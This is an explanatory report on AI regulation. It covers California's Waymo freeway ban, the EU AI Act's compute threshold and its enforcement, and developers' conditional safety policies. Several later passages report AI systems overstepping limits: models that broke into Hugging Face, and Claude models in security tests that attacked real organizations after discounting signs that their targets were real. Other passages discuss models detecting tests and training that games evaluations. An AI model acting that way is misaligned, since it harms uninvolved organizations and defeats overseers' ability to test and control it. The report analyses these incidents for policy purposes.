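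Six days later the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will stay until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was its second freeway pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

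Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV imposed the ban because a specific fault had recurred, not because it expected driverless cars to be flawless. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, had complained in July that people hold the cars to that standard while accepting human drivers' deadly record (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Road workers in a closed lane don't expect traffic, and one car at freeway speed could kill several of them. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety there, and the IIHS comparison included no freeway driving.

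Because of the ban, some passengers will take slower routes and others will drive themselves. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, a few people will be hurt as a result. No independent study has settled whether they are. But the DMV didn't have to weigh that uncertainty against the loss of the whole service, since Waymo could keep driving on city streets. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 1.5 million driverless rides in the state in September.

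### Why regulators could respond quickly

The DMV could act within days partly because it can withdraw permission by type of road. A court that stops trusting AI-drafted filings, or a medical board that stops trusting an AI scribe, usually has to restrict the tool for everyone or not at all, because a narrower restriction would require knowing which cases or patients the tool handles badly.

Road safety officials can also compare driverless cars with human drivers. Police have recorded crashes for decades, and the federal government estimates how far people drive, so anyone can work out roughly how often human drivers crash in Phoenix. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often doctors make serious mistakes when renewing prescriptions in Utah, or how often arbitrators misread the law.

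Crashes are also frequent enough that a change in the cars' safety would show up quickly. Waymo drove about 220 million miles in the 18 months to June 2026, or about 12 million a month. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, that would mean three or four injury crashes a month. If an update made the cars only as safe as human drivers, the number would rise to about 18, and someone could notice within a month or two. A breast screening programme, by contrast, has to wait two years to count the cancers it missed.

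Measuring these advantages requires data that companies don't have to publish. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo was the only company whose published mileage Teoh and colleagues could use. They counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that met or might have met their police-report test, all but three in 2023. Without usable mileage, they couldn't tell whether Cruise's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

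Even though they had Waymo's mileage, three researchers had to read hundreds of crash accounts, and their results appeared 18 months after the last crash they covered. They call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for better federal monitoring. If companies had to report driverless miles by city and road type, regulators could calculate crash rates for Zoox and Tesla too. This would cost little, since the companies need to track their cars' locations anyway.

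## The European Union's AI Act and its computing threshold

Regulators can measure a driverless car's crashes per mile, but they have no such figure for a general-purpose AI model, which may draft a contract for one user and look for software flaws for another. In its AI Act, the European Union (EU) instead used the amount of computation that goes into training these models, which it could measure, to decide which of them needed the strictest rules. Negotiators chose the threshold in 2023, and experts and several governments now want it changed. The Act also contains protections for people whom AI assesses for jobs and loans, but in 2026 the EU postponed these before they had taken effect.

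### A law that sorted AI by use

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, describes a scheme based on levels of risk that would ban a few uses, place strict duties on "high-risk" ones and require less of the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among the high-risk uses.

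The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were still working on the text. They added a chapter on such models, and the EU published the final law in July 2024.

Wang and Barocas (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* why sorting by use was not enough. Regulators had developed their methods for *predictive AI*, which a company trains for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. The company knows what the system is for, so a law can attach duties to that purpose. The developer of a *generative* model doesn't know how it will be used, because the same model can compare job applicants, write a children's story and draft a legal brief. Each use raises different concerns.

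Generative models are also harder to test. A lender can set aside some old loans, have a predictive system guess which borrowers repaid, and compare the guesses with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task to check this way. Developers test it on sets of questions that often have little in common with real work, and a customer can later change its behaviour through instructions or further training. Responsibility is harder to assign too, because the company that trained the model may never learn what others have built with it.

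Some dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, don't come from any use that a law could list. Even so, Wang and Barocas would rather regulate uses and their consequences wherever possible. They argue that lawmakers who regulate the model itself can base their rules on little except technical features such as its size, and end up with rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

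### The line at 10²⁵ operations

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as posing *systemic risk*, which Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025) define as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market.

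Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model is above the computing threshold, its provider must also notify the Commission and ensure the model's safety and security, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). This means testing the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reducing the risks found, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from attackers.

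In the preamble, lawmakers explained why they used compute. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and notes that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is in use. A company can calculate compute before training starts, though, so it knows in advance whether the extra duties will apply. A number is also harder to dispute than a claim about what a model might be able to do. Wang and Barocas accept these advantages, and add that acting before a system exists matters most when its harm would be irreversible. In Collingridge's terms, compute is one of the few useful facts that regulators can have while control is still easy.

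The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. The model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

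Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold, and it matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training. A smaller Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. It would have exceeded the threshold if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

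Outsiders often can't do this calculation because many companies keep both numbers secret. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ could therefore easily be above or below the threshold, and only someone who has seen the company's records has a figure that is hard to dispute.

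### Why compute has become a worse guide

Since 2024, developers have improved their models' answers by having them reason at length before replying. This uses more compute when the model answers, but under Recital 111, only compute used before deployment counts. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 30 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP to write 500 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 50,000, while its training compute stays the same. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini was much better at competition mathematics than the older GPT-4o, but Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably below the threshold and estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

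A second way around the threshold is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters is trained on five trillion tokens, and a model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of them. Training the small model takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the trillion tokens takes 8 × 10²³. The total is about a sixth of the threshold. Recital 111 counts the computing used to generate training data, but it doesn't mention the computing used to train the larger model, which may be much greater.

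Better methods and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Assuming they cut it to a third each year, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from the end of 2023 with only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's own checks include a real example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Epoch AI estimated the model's compute at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it used test scores alone. Some of the gap may be error in the method, but on those tests the model performed like one above the threshold.

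A company could also aim to stay below the threshold. Wang and Barocas compare this with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

### How many models exceed it

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 22 were probably below it, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out. Among the 33, xAI's Grok-3 took about 42 times as much computing as France's Mistral Large, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

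Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. Steady growth from Epoch AI's 33 to that range would give roughly 55 to 85 models at the end of 2026, although the two counts may use different definitions.

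Raising the threshold tenfold would only temporarily reduce the number of models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to the number above 10²⁵ in mid-2025. The range was 10 to 80, depending on how fast the industry grows. By 2030 the central projection is over 200. Epoch AI assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. The threshold would have to rise at that pace to keep its position relative to the largest models.

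### Too low or the wrong measure

The lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full new legislative process.

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported revising it. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have changed it since.

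Critics complain that the threshold is too low, so that it covers models that are no longer remarkable, and that compute is the wrong measure, because it is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but make the second worse.

The law firm Pinsent Masons described this conflict in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had built strong models with relatively little computing. There is a sound argument for raising the threshold, which would fit the EU's effort to reduce red tape, and another for lowering it, since developers can now build strong models with less computing.

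The table shows the conflict with invented figures. It assumes that 15 models in the world are dangerous enough to need the extra duties.

| Line (FLOP) | Models above it | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 200 | 14 | 186 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 70 | 12 | 58 | 3 |
| 10²⁶ | 30 | 9 | 21 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations exempts 37 harmless models but also three additional dangerous ones. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once would require a better measure.

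A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of regulated models manageable, since Epoch AI's central projection is that only 11 models in 2030 will have used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. But a dangerous model would no longer be covered merely because competitors had built bigger ones.

The Act has a procedure for each mistake. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. In the notification, it can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply.

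The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's size, the quality of its training data and its compute. A designation could cover a small, distilled model with dangerous abilities, but only if someone notices the model. Unlike a company seeking an exemption, its developer has no reason to come forward.

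The Commission's plans for 2026 seem to have favoured the first problem. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritised a review of the compute threshold over work on the criteria for systemic risk. The opposite order would have been better, because a dangerous model below the threshold may go untested, which is worse than making the developer of a harmless model above it do some unnecessary testing.

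Better criteria won't remove the need for a compute threshold, because capability tests are also unreliable, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Compute works best for identifying which models to examine closely, and test results should then determine how strict the duties are.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It immediately had a case to consider, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic also said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

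The Commission first used its powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

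By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open one that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Both companies in these cases had models well above the threshold by 2025, but the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and these models did their damage during tests. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asked whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because they never released it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count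 as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption reflects product law's assumption that a product becomes dangerous when it reaches customers. That was reasonable for software that did nothing until someone installed it, but it is a poor fit for a model that can break into other people's computers while its developer is still testing it, and no change to the compute threshold would correct that.

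Staffing limits what the Commission can check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in the autumn. If 55 to 85 models are above the threshold, there is less than one person per model. This is the best safety argument for raising the threshold, because a small staff could then concentrate on the most powerful models. An open letter to EU leaders, which the newsletter also describes, calls instead for more capacity. Its signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

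### The Digital Omnibus

In mid-2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly changed the dates for high-risk AI and kept the computing threshold as it was. Duties for uses such as hiring and lending will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery, will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay also applies to the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

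The case for delay is that companies couldn't yet know how to comply. The Act states the high-risk duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to have obeyed the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then another in August 2025. Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

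Without standards, a bank that scores loan applicants with AI would have had to guess what testing and documentation were enough, pay for them, and perhaps pay again when the standards arrived. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks welcomed the postponement. The original date might not have helped applicants much either, if neither the bank nor its regulator could tell whether the system met the requirements.

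The people who argue against delay disagree about the rules themselves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk duties excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, companies will face the same bad rules in 2027 as they would have in 2026.

Someone who thinks the duties are necessary would object instead that employers and banks can go on using AI in the meantime, and that anyone a faulty program turns down before December 2027 won't have the Act's protection. Other laws on discrimination and personal data still apply, but the Commission's overview describes existing law as insufficient for the problems AI creates. The Collingridge dilemma also applies, since companies may build their hiring and lending around the lighter rules.

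Whether the delay was worthwhile depends largely on how the EU uses the time. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for assessing how AI systems affect people's rights. But the other standards were still unfinished in October. If companies need a year to put a standard into practice, the rest would have to be ready by December 2026 for companies to meet the new date.

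In November 2025, the Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates now in the final law. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these more easily, but the duties will now start in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, unless the EU postpones them again.

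The EU could have postponed only the high-risk duties that depended on the missing standards and kept the original date for simpler ones, such as telling job applicants that AI helped to assess them. The Omnibus itself added a ban, effective in December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban needs no technical standard, and more capable image generators would only make the abuse worse, so lawmakers had no reason to delay it. Companies have also had a similarly simple duty since August 2026 to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

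## AI developers' conditional safety promises

The companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, began writing rules for dangers that grow with capability before any law required it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training.

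These companies were writing rules about abilities that no model had yet, whereas a medical board writing a rule about AI scribes can look at notes with errors in them. The companies were also betting that they could fix their models' faults before any model gained those abilities.

### How an if–then commitment works

An *if–then commitment* is a rule that a company imposes on itself. If a model shows a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before it trains the model further or releases it. Nobody has to forecast when the danger will come. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists within a year and someone who expects it never will can both accept the rule, because it requires little until the capability appears.

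The company has to notice the capability in time, so Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin. The company would repeat its tests whenever *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and each test was supposed to show that the model was still at least a sixfold increase away from the threshold. A model with that margin couldn't cross the threshold before the next test. But after a year, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy's update page that its methods couldn't measure such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

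Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, expecting to specify them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

### The biological weapons threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

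Anthropic started with quick tests of biological knowledge, but its models eventually passed most of them, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, because a person who gets good answers from a model may still fail in the laboratory. So it supported a large trial of real laboratory work. In the post announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the results were ambiguous and that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

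It's easy to see how a trial like this could fail to settle the question. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory task without AI, and a model raises that to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

people in each group, or nearly 400 novices doing supervised laboratory work. With 50 in each group, the trial would miss a real doubling about 70% of the time.

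In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before it was clear whether they were required. They include *classifiers*, programs that read users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. Other measures guard against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic says it could put these safeguards in place without much difficulty. Some of the burden presumably falls on biologists whose harmless requests the classifiers block.

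In effect, Anthropic had changed the condition from "if the model can do this" to "if we can't show that it can't". This is sensible when the harm is irreversible, and it kept the company from trusting its models too soon. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and few of them were persuaded when it could say only that it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed one.

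### What changed in February 2026

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. But a footnote added in 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

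Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer should be able to make a strong argument, for each threshold, that its models won't cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and an appendix lists the few situations in which it would still delay.

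| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Stop, unless Anthropic uses the 2024 footnote | No duty to delay |

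The last row matters most, because it is the situation in which a company is most tempted to cut corners. It also looks like the normal state of the industry. In July 2026 Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three developers, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. (Mistral told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls.)

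In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must say whether it thinks its models pose a significant risk, regardless of how dangerous other companies' models are. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals would do so anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report. Outsiders learn more than they did under the old policy, but the company has more freedom to continue.

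"Highly capable" is also defined as describing a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). METR may have used a different baseline, but a result this close to the threshold is likely to produce the same argument as the biology tests did. Anthropic had already faced this problem two weeks before the revision, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for AI research and admitted that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

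### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had three reasons for the change: it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness than safety, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. For the last reason, Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights. According to the report, security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

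The main argument for making safety promises conditional is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

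Whether that's right depends on four quantities. Let *r* be the risk from Anthropic's own models and *a* the risk it adds by pushing rivals to go faster. Let *s* be the risk that its research and example remove, and *d* the risk added when its customers move to less careful companies. A pause lowers the total risk if

r + a > s + d

Anthropic emphasizes *s* and *d*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* emphasizes *a*, describing a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes part of this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead gives the company more influence over others but "also accelerates the field".

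Nobody has measured any of the four, and the company estimating them profits from continuing. Promising in advance was supposed to avoid that conflict of interest. According to Semafor, a board member described the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but Odysseus had himself tied there because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them.

### The critics

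Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment from an AI company worthless. This wider loss of trust may matter more. An if–then commitment lets society postpone a burdensome safeguard, trusting that it will be in place when needed. If the company can rewrite the condition as the threshold approaches, postponing the safeguard was a mistake.

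The best-known criticism came on 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by the Center for AI Safety and many prominent scientists, lawyers and technologists, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company".

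Anthropic announced the February revision in a long post that admitted what hadn't worked, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word better fits some smaller changes. Few people read footnotes, and in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended one so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. It published that change too.

The signatories also disagree about what Anthropic should do. They include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster. They can agree that the company's reputation for safety is undeserved without agreeing that it should have kept its promise to pause.

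Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a different objection in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf argues that the policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current models, such as ordinary errors and help with fraud. The policy does cover only catastrophic risks. Anthropic answers that it has other policies for other harms, which is reasonable but incomplete, because no developer has promised to stop training a model over errors such as invented court cases.

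### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for each danger it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open entirely new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during its development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

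Both companies' promises also depend partly on competitors, as Anthropic's had since the 2024 footnote. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version says the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

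Each exception is defensible alone, but together they mean that one careless developer could release all three companies from some of their duties when the danger is greatest. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this problem, which is one reason Anthropic gives for wanting one.

### Whether alignment faults will be fixed in time

The classifiers and security measures protect against people who misuse a model. Other safeguards depend on *alignment*, getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. If alignment training works well enough, a company can safely let very capable models do more of its own research. Amodei's position depends on this. He writes that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026)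 objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Some evidence supports the optimists. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

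In the same work, training models directly on cases resembling the test improved their scores on that test but not their results on separate audits. A company that looked only at the test would have concluded that it had fixed the fault.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Lindsey's finding matters more to rule-makers, since models in use keep encountering situations that nobody trained them for.

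Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents during security tests describes one such situation. Its models believed they were attacking simulated targets, but a setup error had connected them to real systems. They discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on. Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned and reckless, and found no attempt to hide it. A human security tester who noticed the same signs would probably have stopped to ask. Outside organizations that hadn't agreed to take part in any test bore the consequences of the error.

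Clean test results are also weaker evidence here than in the earlier cases. The 3/n rule used for Utah's prescriptions assumes that the tests resemble real use. After 3,000 tests without misbehavior, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.1%, but only for situations like those tested. If a model can tell when it is being tested, even a million clean results may be little evidence of how it behaves in real use.

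The break-even formula for dropping a safeguard is p > 1 − k/B, where *p* is the developer's confidence that the fault is gone, *k* is the cost of keeping the safeguard, and *B* is the expected harm it would prevent if the fault were still there. If the safeguard is a delay that costs $5 billion and would prevent $500 billion of expected harm, the required confidence is 1 − 5/500, or 99%.

That is the threshold for society as a whole. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own *B* is $50 billion, and its threshold is 90%. A company that is 95% sure it has fixed the fault would go ahead, though everyone else would be better off if it waited. These figures are invented, but any company that pays the full cost of delay and only part of the cost of a disaster will require too little evidence, however sincere it is.

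### Acting on forecasts or building resilience

An if–then commitment lets a company decide on its response now and carry it out when evidence arrives. This seemed to resolve the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, but Anthropic's experience with biology shows its weakness. The evidence was ambiguous, and gathering better evidence took longer than building the next model.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on predicting dangerous capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They think governments should instead build *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. They want governments to monitor how people use AI, collect reports of failures, and strengthen defenses outside the model.

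Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a message designed to trick someone into giving up a password. A request for a persuasive email to a company's staff could come from a marketing department or a thief, and a model has no way to distinguish the two. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people. Email filters and secure logins have access to more of the context, and they also work against criminals who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same applies to many supposed AI dangers. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure.

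This argument is strong when faults cause many small, recoverable harms. Following it would have helped in the courts, where looking up a citation catches an invented case whichever tool produced it. The argument is weaker for an engineered disease, because society may not recover from the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenses exist there too, such as screening orders at laboratories that make DNA. Those defenses are worth building in any case, but they take years, and someone has to decide what companies may release in the meantime.

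The disagreement is partly about whether a model's capability predicts how dangerous it is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable model does harm only once people give it power in the world, which usually happens slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The security-test incidents are some evidence against this, since those models reached other organizations' computers before any customer had deployed them. The incidents also support the case for resilience, because better-defended organizations would have kept the models out.

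### Amodei's proposals

By mid-2026 Amodei no longer thought voluntary promises and transparency laws were enough. In June, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he had called for governments to test frontier models and block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down so safety work could catch up.

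His November essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or further training.
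- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A company might, for example, have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

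Several of these apply before a company sells anything, so they would close the gap left by the EU's exemption for testing. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he thinks is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

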